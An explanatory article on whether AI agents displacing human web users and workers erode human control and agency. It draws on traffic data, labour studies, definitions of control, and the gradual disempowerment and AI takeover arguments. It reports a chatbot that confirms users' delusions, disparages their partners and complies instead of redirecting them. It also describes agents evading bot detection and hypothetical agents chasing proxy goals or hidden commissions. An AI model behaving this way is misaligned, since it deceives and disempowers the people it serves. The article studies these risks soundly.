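# Whether AI agents that replace human web users and workers reduce human agency and control

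## What AI agents now do in place of people

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that uses tools or websites to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. For example, a chatbot can answer a shopper's questions about cameras, while an agent can also buy one by opening shop pages, comparing prices, filling in the address and paying. The person or organisation an agent acts for, in this case the shopper, is called its principal. Some agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, run inside a web browser. Others, such as ChatGPT Agent, work across many websites and applications.

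Displacement means an AI agent doing what a person would otherwise have done, and it takes three forms. An agent may read and click in place of a web user. It may do a job that an employer used to give to staff. Or agents may act as both buyer and seller, as in recent experiments where they traded for people and no person took part in the bargaining. Displacement isn't necessarily harmful, since the term covers someone who gladly gives up a tedious errand as well as someone who loses a job. Much of what machines do online isn't displacement, because no person would otherwise have done it.

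People who study AI agents agree that agents are taking over tasks, but disagree about whether people lose control over those tasks as a result. Some argue that economies and states serve people largely because they need people's work and cooperation. As agents supply more of both, that need shrinks, and humanity could gradually lose influence without any AI seizing power, a hypothesis called gradual disempowerment. Others argue that giving work to machines is ordinary delegation, in which people can still instruct, check and dismiss the agent, and end up richer and better able to get what they want.

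### Agents as web users

Most of the measurements so far concern the web. On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, announced that bots had overtaken people online. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that 57.5% of requests came from automated systems and the rest from people. Prince had expected the crossover at the end of 2027 and attributed its early arrival to agents. Cloudflare is well placed to measure this because its network sits between websites and their visitors. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, the company's own account of the shift by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that more than a fifth of the web is behind that network.

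A request is the message a program sends to a web server to ask for one file. When a person opens a news article, the browser requests the page itself, written in a format called HTML, and then sends many more requests for pictures, fonts, scripts and advertisements. A crawler, a program that goes from page to page collecting content, often requests only the text. The bots' share of requests therefore depends heavily on which requests one counts. Prince's figure covers only HTML requests, so it is close to a count of pages opened.

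People still make most web requests when requests of all types are counted together. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), by TechnologyChecker, a company that scans business websites, uses data from Cloudflare's public dashboard. It reports that bots made 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. The provisional figure for September was 36.2%, but part of that came from a jump of about two points on a single day, 24 September, which appeared in the United States, Germany and Singapore at once. The jump looks more like a change in how Cloudflare labels traffic than a change in behaviour.

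Bots already made more than half of HTML requests in 2025, the year before the announcement suggested they overtook people. In its review of 2025, Cloudflare (2025) put people at 47% of HTML requests on 2 December and non-AI bots at 44%. People averaged 43.5% over the whole year, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site citing the same review. Non-AI bots averaged 47.9%, Google's crawler 4.5% and all other AI bots 4.2%, for a combined bot share of about 56.6%. A special report from Cloudflare on the first quarter of 2026 also put bots above half.

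| What Cloudflare counted | Period | Automated | Human | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML requests | 2025, average | about 56.6% | 43.5% | PPC Land |
| HTML requests | 2 December 2025 | about 53% | 47% | Cloudflare |
| HTML requests | early June 2026 | 57.5% | 42.5% | Tom's Hardware |
| All requests | third quarter of 2025 | 30.1% | 69.9% | *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* |
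| All requests | third quarter of 2026 | 35.5% | 64.5% | *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* |

Cloudflare may classify visitors differently in its dashboard and its annual review, so the HTML rows are only roughly comparable. The change of about a point since the 2025 average is small, and most of the bots in that average had nothing to do with AI. The five-point rise over a year in bots' share of all requests is more reliable evidence of change.

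*Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era* (Wildani and Ahmad) lists the sources of the automated third of Cloudflare's traffic as search engine crawlers, advertising networks, programs that check whether a site is still up and, more recently, AI assistants. Some of the traffic is hostile. Slobodan Manic, a website consultant, examined one day of "AI crawler" requests to his own site in August 2026 and reported the results in Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare* (2026). Of about 3,000 requests, 1,510 used the name of Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, but were for password files and private keys. Manic could not check the source addresses but had little doubt that they came from a scanner hunting for credentials. Another 375 came from ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. These figures cover one small site and can't be generalized to the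 whole web, but they show that traffic labeled as AI crawling can include requests that probably have another purpose.

Even well-behaved bots generate a great deal of traffic that benefits no one. Galilee, Papper and Galloni report in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that bots sent Cloudflare's network billions of requests for pages that had not changed since the last visit.

### How many requests one errand makes

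Even when their requests serve somebody, AI agents make far more of them than people do. In TechCrunch's *Online bot traffic will exceed human traffic by 2027, Cloudflare CEO says*, Prince, the chief executive, describes a person shopping for a digital camera who might look at five websites. He says an agent doing the same task will often visit 1,000 times as many. That would be 5,000 sites, though the figure is an illustration, not a measurement. Elsewhere Cloudflare describes an assistant that fetches images, documentation and articles from dozens of unrelated sources to write a single answer, which seems a more ordinary case.

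A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose agents carry out a share *s* of all errands on the web, people carry out the rest, and an agent opens *r* times as many pages per errand as a person. The agents' share of page requests is then

*rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*).

With Prince's ratio of 1,000, agents make half of all page requests when they do about one errand in a thousand. If an agent opens 50 pages where a person opens five, a ratio of 10, they make half when they do one errand in eleven. Agents that make half of all page requests could therefore have taken over 0.1% of what people do online or 9% of it. The ratio also changes as products change, so agent traffic can rise without people handing over any new tasks.

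Cloudflare's chief financial officer, Thomas Seifert, told analysts in the summer of 2026 that non-human traffic could reach 1,000 times human traffic within five years. According to Search Engine Journal, he added that this would not be because human traffic falls, and that he had been wrong at every point so far. His past errors were underestimates. If human traffic holds up while machine traffic multiplies, most of the new traffic is work that no person was doing before.

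### Crawlers and agents

Cloudflare sorts AI crawling by the purpose that each operator declares. Training crawlers collect text for building AI models. Search crawlers index pages so that an assistant can find and cite them later. "User action" covers visits that a program makes because someone has just asked a chatbot a question. In the third quarter of 2026 the division, taken from the dashboard for *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), was as follows:

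- training, 47.6%
- mixed purposes, 38.9%
- search, 8.3%
- user action, 3.7%
- undeclared, 1.6%

These figures are shares of AI crawler requests, not of all traffic, a distinction that news reports sometimes omit. They also depend on Cloudflare's labels. The company has relabelled the series twice since July, and the search share for August 2026 fell from 16.5% to 8.4% between two retrievals. The latest revision did not change the user-action share, which has roughly doubled in a year, from 1.8%.

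Training crawlers displace no one, because no person would otherwise have read 30 million shop catalogues to build a language model. The relevant category for displacement of web users is user action, which is small. AI assistants made 3.35% of requests from verified bots, those whose identity Cloudflare has confirmed, in the third quarter of 2026. Bots of all kinds made 35.5% of all requests. If every bot were verified, identified assistants would account for about 1.2% of requests on the network. This is a rough ceiling, and their true share is lower because many bots are unverified.

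The main complaint in flyingpenguin's angry blog post, *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, is that Prince blamed agents for a change that Cloudflare's own categories trace mainly to other bots. The post also notes that Cloudflare sells a service that charges crawlers for access, and so profits from alarm about them. The evidence does not establish that Prince lied. His HTML figure is real, and even Manic, a critic of the company's marketing, accepts it. But the post is more convincing than Prince on the cause of the change. Weiss and colleagues make the same mistake as Prince when they write that "agent traffic" has crossed a threshold and cite as proof that more than half of traffic is non-human.

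However, this ceiling covers only programs that announce themselves. An agent that works through an ordinary browser on its user's own computer can look much like its user to a server. In The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, says modern bots can fake their way past checks that examine a single moment. Cloudflare now sells a tool that watches mouse movement and typing rhythm over a whole visit. Some unknown part of the 64.5% classed as human is therefore agents.

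### Where the 7,851% figure comes from

Nearly every article on the subject reports that traffic from AI agents grew by 7,851% in a year. The figure comes from HUMAN Security, a firm that protects websites against fraud, which announced it in a press release on 26 March 2026 (HUMAN Security, 2026). *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online* (Mitchell, 2026) wrongly credits it to Cloudflare. Fortune (2026) gives the correct source and quotes the analyst Rudy Yang, who says such figures vary so much because no provider can see the whole web.

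For *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), HUMAN Security counted interactions with its own customers' websites and compared 2025 with 2024. It divided AI traffic into three classes: training crawlers, scrapers that fetch fresh information for AI products, and "agentic AI", defined as autonomous systems that navigate pages, fill in forms and carry out transactions. Agentic traffic grew by 7,851%, to about 80 times its earlier volume. The 2024 volume was very low, as the firm warns, because most of the products did not exist yet. By December 2025 agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, compared with 74% for training crawlers and 24% for scrapers.

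About 77% of the agents' activity was on product and search pages, 8.8% on account pages, 5% on login steps and 2.3% on checkout pages. Combined with the December share, the checkout figure means that about four in every 10,000 AI-driven interactions were an agent at a checkout. HUMAN Security treats these visits as purchases without direct human involvement, which was largely theoretical before 2025. Many of them may be, but an agent can reach a checkout page without completing an order. The count also does not distinguish agents that paid on their own from those that stopped and asked their users to confirm, a difference that matters greatly for user control.

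The count also doesn't separate out transactions with agents on both sides. A shop's server can record that an agent visited, but no traffic log records whether an agent, a conventional pricing program or a manager set the shop's own prices and offers.

### Whether people are visiting less

If agents were displacing web users on a large scale, human traffic should fall. This may be a better test than bots' share of traffic, and overall, human traffic has not fallen. HUMAN Security found that human traffic to its customers grew by 3.1% in 2025, while automated traffic grew by 23.5%. Cloudflare's measure of traffic, which excludes bots, peaked in 2025 at 19% above its January level.

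Weiss and colleagues report, however, that human traffic to some of the most heavily crawled categories of site fell by as much as 40% in less than a year. Small publishers lost 60% of their traffic from search engines, according to data from the analytics firm Chartbeat cited by PPC Land (2026). People are evidently reading fewer source pages. Summaries that appear above search results seem to cause most of this decline, since AI tools themselves still received under 2% of desktop visits early in 2026. A summary replaces some of a person's reading, but it takes no action on the person's behalf and so is not an agent in the sense above. So far, the web data show machines replacing a good deal of human reading, but only a small amount of human buying, booking and form-filling.

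### Agents as workers

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which judges rate its work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

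That is more than a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, so arguments that depend on agents being incapable look weak. The score measures what agents can do in tests, on work that people had already done. It doesn't show how many clients have replaced people with agents. A client who gave every project to the best of these agents would get an inferior result nearly six times in ten, and would need someone who could identify the inferior results.

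Employment records can help show, with a delay, whether AI is replacing workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do and tracks employment by age group from late 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment suffered a relative fall of 13%, after controlling for other changes at their firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks, with no similar pattern where it mostly assists workers.

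In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, in 11 occupations that chatbots were expected to affect, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Many workers used chatbots and reported time savings of about 3% on average. Chatbot use had no detectable effect on their earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. Gimbel, Kinder, Kendall and colleagues (2025), at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, examined whether the mix of occupations in the United States had shifted unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. They found no discernible disruption after 33 months.

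These results conflict less than they seem to. A firm can stop hiring juniors without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff, and the Danish study covered mainly people already in work. A 13% relative fall among one age group in one set of occupations can also be too small to show in a national total. The American payroll finding is more open to dispute, because interest rates rose and a boom in technology hiring ended in the same years. The pattern remained when technology firms were excluded, which strengthens the finding, but the study was not an experiment. All three studies also cover a period when people mostly used chatbots. Their data end before any agent could complete more than a few per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so a finding of little effect in 2025 is only weak evidence that the effect will be small in 2027.

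### Writing and directing

The companies that build AI agents have gone furthest in using them. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. But it estimated that Claude led only 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Leading that work includes deciding what to try next, rather than only carrying out what someone else has specified.

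Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a similar division in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The remaining 12% can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, because DeepMind counted code changes, while Anthropic used its own models to rate research work. The trend matters more than the level. Anthropic put the share that Claude led at under 1% as recently as February.

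These figures give some support to defenders of delegation, who can say that AI has taken over the typing while engineers still make the decisions. But according to the same filing, code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Other things equal, an engineer responsible for 45 times as much code has a forty-fifth of the time to think about each part. That engineer might control far more than before, or might be approving work that nobody has properly read.

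These counts record who carried out an action, but control depends on whether the person an agent works for could set the goal, change it and reliably get it. An agent that opens 5,000 pages and buys exactly the camera its user wanted adds 5,000 requests to the machine traffic in Cloudflare's chart, although the user has lost no control. The chart barely changes when an agent makes one checkout visit and spends money on terms its user would have refused. DeepMind's 88% has the same limitation, because it includes engineers who throw out a design and start again as well as those who add one line to a change the machine had already settled.

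## Control and agency: what exactly could be lost

Whether an engineer who approves 45 times as much code has lost control of it depends on what control is, and few writers on AI and "loss of control" define it. They usually mean losing control of the AI itself, as when an autonomous system does something harmful and its overseers can't stop it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether people can still do what they want to do. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will stay hungry. Their definition of control is the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and wouldn't come about anyway, and then to attain them reliably, which they shorten to setting and getting goals.

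The definition's qualifications rule out control over the sunrise, which comes whatever anyone does, and over winning the lottery by honest play, which is possible but far from reliable. Chin and colleagues set no general threshold for "plausibly" or "reliably". An engineer might require a machine to run 95% of the time, while a traveller might settle for arriving unless something extraordinary happens. This flexibility lets them apply the definition to governments and households as well as power stations. Its drawback is that someone who learns to want only what is easy to get will seem as much in control as someone who gets difficult things done.

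Control also depends on the goal. Chin and colleagues say that an entity, which may be a person, a company or a country, controls a goal if the goal is plausible and the entity has a system with a high chance of achieving it. A system is whatever the entity uses to reach the goal. The entity is in control generally if it sets only plausible goals and uses only systems with a high chance of achieving them. A shopper with a good shopping agent may therefore control the goal of buying a camera for under $400 but have no way to keep the purchase private.

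### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues draw four requirements for control from management theory and from cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback in machines and living things. One is the ability to set and change goals. Suppose a tourist driving to the airport runs into heavy traffic. She can take another road, book a later flight and save most of the holiday, or stay at home if the weather at the destination has turned dangerous. Each time, she gives up a lower goal to protect a higher one. If she refuses to leave her planned route, she loses both the flight and the holiday. Similarly, an organisation that has bought an expensive AI system for one purpose may keep pursuing that purpose after it has stopped making sense, because replacing the system would cost too much.

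Reaching a goal also takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A truck driver watches the road, decides to slow down, brakes, and looks again to see what has changed. Low sun can keep him from seeing the road, drink or fatigue can impair his decision, and worn brakes can keep the truck from slowing. Sensing can also fail without anyone noticing. A bus company that reviews its routes using only data from its timetable app will hardly notice its elderly passengers, and may cut services that many of them use. Similarly, if a shopper's agent reports that it has found the cheapest camera and she knows nothing else about the market, she can't tell whether it missed a cheaper one.

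A control loop can work correctly and still be too weak. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist set out in 1956, says that a system must have enough capacity to counteract the disturbances it meets. A heater may switch on at the right moment and still leave the room freezing because a blizzard removes heat faster than the heater can supply it. A thermostat that checks the temperature once a day is too slow, however powerful the boiler. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, so an owner who caps the boiler to save fuel reduces only what it will do. Volume can also exceed capacity, as when an office that can answer any single request for information misses its legal deadlines because 1,000 arrive together. The engineer with 45 times as much code may have the same problem.

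The remaining requirement is alignment. Most people reach their goals with the help of others who have goals of their own, and these goals need to be compatible only where they affect each other. A delivery company has no reason to care that a driver wants to learn the guitar. But if it pays him a bonus for completed deliveries and counts a delivery whenever he scans a barcode at the right address, he can scan the parcels and keep them. The driver is then in control instead of the company. Misalignment can also arise between equals, as when one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires staff to raise output. An AI agent that pursues a measurable stand-in for what its principal wants can fail its principal as the driver does, even without dishonesty.

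There is often a trade-off between alignment and capacity. A company that dictates every turn of a driver's route makes theft harder, but it also stops the driver from going around a closed road. Similarly, requiring an AI agent to get approval for each step keeps it close to its instructions but leaves it little room to deal with the unexpected.

### Losing control when no AI gains it

Since any of the four requirements can fail on its own, people can lose control without any AI acquiring it. Anyone can now generate fake evidence easily, but checking evidence still takes a lot of work, so courts, for example, may receive more material than they can check to establish the facts. In a 2011 case that Chin and colleagues cite, two booksellers on Amazon used automatic repricing programs that reacted to each other until the price of one book passed $23 million. Neither seller could expect to sell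 the book at that price, and the programs had gained no control.

Replacing staff with AI can also reduce a company's control over the quality of its service, as it did for a while at Klarna, a payments company. In 2024, Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its headcount. Klarna answered routine queries faster, but its service on unusual ones got worse. The company later admitted that it had gone too far and resumed hiring.

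Today's shopping agents have no goals of their own, but this is only partly reassuring, because the definition of loss of control covers such agents too. The definition is so broad that "loss of control" is less alarming than it sounds. Chin and colleagues count missed trains and lost elections as losses of control, and say that such losses have always been common. By that definition, hardly anyone could deny that AI agents cause some loss of control. The disagreement is over which losses people can recover from, and which spread to the goals they care about most.

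Writing about AI takeover, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguished three forms of human disempowerment, which Chin and colleagues summarise. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get desirable things. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future.

Only domination requires an AI that gives orders or otherwise rules. If buying agents take every concert ticket within a second of its release, a fan with money and a free evening is incapacitated in a small way, though no agent has given her an order. Disenfranchised people could live in great comfort, with all the tickets they wanted but no say in what their society becomes. They could also lose influence only relative to machines and still have more of it, in absolute terms, than their grandparents did.

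### Control at one level and not another

A system can lose a part without failing as a whole. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York, though late. The crew would have lost control of the ship, but the company would have kept control of the goal the ship served.

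Giving up control at a lower level can even strengthen it at a higher one. A shepherd with a good dog moves the flock without directing any single sheep. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci describes a "control paradox" of this kind, and Chin and colleagues illustrate it with managers who restrict skilled staff so tightly that the staff can't find the best solution to a hard problem. The definition supports defenders of delegation most strongly in such cases. A shopper who lets an agent decide which 50 pages to open gives up a choice she probably never cared about, and may get a better camera. The comparison with the shepherd holds only as long as she can see what the agent has done and stop it.

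Chin and colleagues consider the control held by individuals, by coordinated groups such as companies and states, and by humanity as a whole. One change can affect these differently. A delivery company that introduces algorithms to set routes and pay may gain control of its costs while its drivers lose control of their earnings. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens may strengthen its own control and weaken theirs. Control can also be lost without anyone else gaining it. By late 2025 three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied an estimated 88% of the language-model services that businesses built into their own software. A fault at one of them could make thousands of firms lose control at the same moment.

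Humanity is the hardest case because it has no central authority and no stated aims. It has still exercised control on a planetary scale. Scientists detected that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. This counts against the conclusion some writers draw, that humanity never had control and so can't lose it. But one success doesn't establish that humanity was generally in control before AI, and its record on war suggests otherwise. Anyone who argues that AI agents will make humanity lose control therefore needs to name goals that people could once reach together and would no longer be able to.

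### Agency

Agency, as distinct from control, is a person's capacity to form their own judgements and act on them. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, break agency in general into seven capacities:

- representing one's surroundings, one's own state and the available options
- having goals and directing effort towards them
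- attaching expected values to the options
- choosing and starting an action
- planning over time and monitoring progress
- learning from the gap between what one expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less independently

Each capacity comes in degrees, so Chai and Railton describe agents by their profiles rather than ranking them on a single scale. A sponge larva, which can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, has these capacities only to a low degree. Chai and Railton are mainly interested in how much of each capacity AI agents have, but their list is just as useful for asking what people keep when an AI agent takes over a task.

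Agency and control don't always go together. A prisoner may think clearly and act on her own judgement wherever the prison allows, yet get almost nothing she wants. A rich man with excellent staff may get whatever he asks for and rarely have to plan or weigh options himself. Chai and Railton also argue that people learn by acting, because results can contradict the beliefs behind the action. This suggests that people displaced by agents can lose a way of learning even if they keep control. A manager who has agents run a project from start to finish may reach every target but miss the surprises that would have corrected her understanding of the business. She will notice only when she sets a new goal and that understanding turns out to be wrong.

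### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI use affects people's judgement. When it came out, two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, whose chatbot the study examined. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote the paper that proposed the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. The researchers measured what they call situational disempowerment, which is narrower than a loss of control. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. "Actions" include those that others take on the person's behalf, and "values" means lasting principles, not passing preferences.

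Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort her beliefs by persuading her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic need above nature, contrary to her own values. Or, if she is short of time and has it draft her public comment, the draft might misstate her position, so that her action is wrong even though she understood and judged the matter correctly.

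A person can lack control without being situationally disempowered. Sharma and colleagues describe a person who values deep friendships, reads the people around her accurately and invests in them, but whose friends live far away or have other priorities. She isn't situationally disempowered, because the concept concerns how she perceives, judges and acts within her circumstances. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, however, she lacks control over a goal that may matter to her more than any other.

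The study covered consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model first screened out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each distortion, and a tool summarised the patterns without showing researchers anyone's chats. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale, so the rates are better read as orders of magnitude than as precise figures. In its own account of the study, Anthropic reports the following severe rates.

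| Potential for | What counts as severe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms delusions or presents invented information | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions across different areas of life | about 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations for each type of distortion. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

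The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which came up in around 40% of all conversations. The study didn't examine shopping agents or coding agents at work, but this pattern suggests that having an AI write a program carries less of this risk than having it write a message to a partner.

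In the severe cases, the chatbot told users that their suspicions of surveillance were "CONFIRMED", called their partners toxic or narcissistic, and wrote romantic messages with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users mostly asked for this and seldom objected, which is closer to careless delegation than to manipulation. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily ceding their judgement to a chatbot that complied when it could have redirected them.

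### Potential and harm

These rates measure the potential for disempowerment, most of which may never have led to harm. Sharma and colleagues draw an analogy with doctors, who control access to medicines and shape patients' understanding of their illnesses. This gives doctors the potential to disempower patients, but a good doctor never does so. To find actual disempowerment, they looked for signs within the conversation, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent ("it wasn't me"). They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100, and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, about one in 5,600. They detected no actual distortion of value judgements.

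They think these figures are probably a lower bound, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to say so. But a model inferred the harm from text, and nobody interviewed the users or tracked them across conversations. The results also come from a single company's chatbot.

The data on change over time come from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Risky subjects became more common, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects can't fully explain the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, whereas a new model would be expected to cause a sudden jump.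 The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models improve, fewer users complain about basic failures, which would make other kinds of conversation a larger part of the sample. The trend is therefore weak evidence that AI use in general is becoming more disempowering.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations flagged for each of the three distortions. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users' values or actions had actually been distorted, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated less obliging answers. Still, the finding weakens the most obvious evidence that delegation is working, which is user satisfaction, because people misled by an agent have no reason to complain until they find out.

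Training on people's preferences may not correct this. Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to draw one. They then selected the answers from Claude to these conversations that one of Anthropic's preference models scored highest. This neither reduced nor substantially increased the proportion of disempowering answers.

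### Why deference and lost skills may be harmless

Despite these findings, Sharma and colleagues hold that deferring to an AI is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions the person wouldn't endorse. Children rightly defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which they cede authority. They take the same view of lost skills. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still sees the world as accurately and acts on her values as faithfully as before. Losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to perceive the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values.

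Both conclusions follow from a definition based on outcomes rather than capacities. They are persuasive for navigation, but less so for the skill of telling a good argument from a bad one, because a person needs that skill to know when deferring is safe. The paper's exception would cover this case, but it may be a large exception, since much of the work that AI agents now take over is weighing evidence and options.

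Sharma and colleagues also suggest how individual distortions could affect an economy. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before competing with autonomous agents. If those teams produce work that departs from human values but win because they are faster, important work will drift away from what people want, even though a person is still involved in all of it. The study contains no evidence that this has begun.

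### Three hard cases

A user whose agent lies to her and empties her bank account has lost control or agency under all of these definitions, but the definitions disagree about the cases below.

| Case | Control | Situational empowerment | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who relies on satellite navigation | Kept, probably increased | Kept | Slightly reduced |
| Constitutional monarch | Lost over government, kept in private life | Depends on the monarch's values | Judgement kept, public action mostly lost |
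| Contented person with a benevolent guardian | Lost, unless the guardian would obey | Kept, if the guardian reads their values correctly | Mostly unused, and possibly lost |

The driver is the easiest case. A device that detects a closed road and suggests another route helps her reach the same destination, which Chin and colleagues count as a gain. They accept the loss of a skill when the new tool lets the person do more overall, as when matches replaced rubbing sticks together. Her agency shrinks a little because she no longer plans routes or learns the streets. Her control also depends on the device, and on a mountain road without a signal she may be unable to reach places her parents found with a map.

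Now suppose the device's maker takes money to send drivers past certain shops. She still arrives on time, so she keeps control of the goal of arriving. But she falsely believes she is on the quickest route, which makes her situationally disempowered. On Chin and colleagues' definition, she has lost something only if taking the quickest route was one of her goals. A shopping agent that earns a hidden commission raises the same problem, and the definition based on beliefs seems the better guide in that case.

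The definition based on control works better for the monarch. Ministers govern in her name and she signs the laws they put in front of her. She could formally refuse, but no British monarch has done so since 1708. She can't set the government's goals, so she has no control over it. Whether she is situationally disempowered depends on her character. Signing a law she thinks wrong expresses her values if she puts constitutional duty above her own opinions, but betrays them if she puts her opinions first. Two monarchs with identical powers could therefore get opposite results, which is reasonable for a measure of integrity but odd for a measure of power. In Bales's terms, the monarch resembles someone disenfranchised but not incapacitated, since she has wealth but no say in government.

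People could end up in the position of a constitutional monarch if companies and states kept acting in their name while AI agents made the decisions. But this comparison is too comforting in one way, because when monarchs lost control of government, parliaments and eventually millions of voters gained it. If AI agents took over from ministers, no group of people would necessarily gain control.

The definitions differ most on the case of a man whose guardian manages his money, home and appointments, tells him the truth and arranges everything as he would wish. His beliefs are accurate, his values are his own, and the actions taken for him match those values, so under a literal reading of Sharma and colleagues' definition he isn't disempowered. Yet because he hands over so many decisions, their rating scheme would probably place him at severe, the highest level, for potential action distortion,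 even though none of that potential has been realised. They also warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for a user's risks disempowering the user, even if its intentions are good.

Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the comforts a man's guardian provides are like the sunrise, because they arrive whatever he does. Whether he has control depends on what would happen if he wanted something else. Suppose he decides to move to the coast and his guardian thinks it unwise. If the guardian arranges the move anyway, the man had control all along and the guardian was in effect his servant, but if the guardian kindly declines, the man never had control. Until that day, the two arrangements could look identical, and he would be equally content with either.

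After years of good care, he might also stop wanting anything his guardian would refuse, and he would then achieve every goal he sets. Taken literally, the definition would count him as fully in control. To avoid that result, we have to consider the goals he could form as well as those he has. This makes agency relevant again, because a man who no longer forms his own judgements has few new goals to test.

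The definitions disagree about whether an ability counts when nobody uses it. Situational empowerment depends on what happens to a person, control on what would happen if the person's goals changed, and agency on what the person can still judge and do unaided. Control is the most useful of the three for AI agents, because the argument that displacement is ordinary delegation depends on people's ability to instruct, check and dismiss their agents. Users who have never tried to overrule an agent don't know whether they have that ability.

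## The argument that institutions serve people because they need them

A shopper can test her control over an agent by overruling it, but nobody can run the same test on a whole economy or state. If companies and governments serve people mainly because they need people's work, that dependence will be hard to see until it ends. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could end it. By "alignment" they mean the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to economies, states and cultures as well as to AI. Their argument has six claims:

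1. Economies, states and other large social systems mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them on course: deliberate human action, such as voting and buying, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
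4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme case may not survive.

The economy as a whole could move away from what people want even if no AI sought power and every agent did exactly what its principal asked.

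### Explicit influence and implicit alignment

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company, give to a cause or refuse to work for an industry they dislike. Implicit alignment needs no such intention, as Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with a cup of coffee. People in rich countries can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas all do their part, mostly out of self-interest. The system serves the coffee drinker because she has money, and she has money mainly because she can do work that someone else will pay for. If machines grew, shipped and served the coffee, and did her job too, there might be no reason for anyone to sell her coffee, even if it were plentiful.

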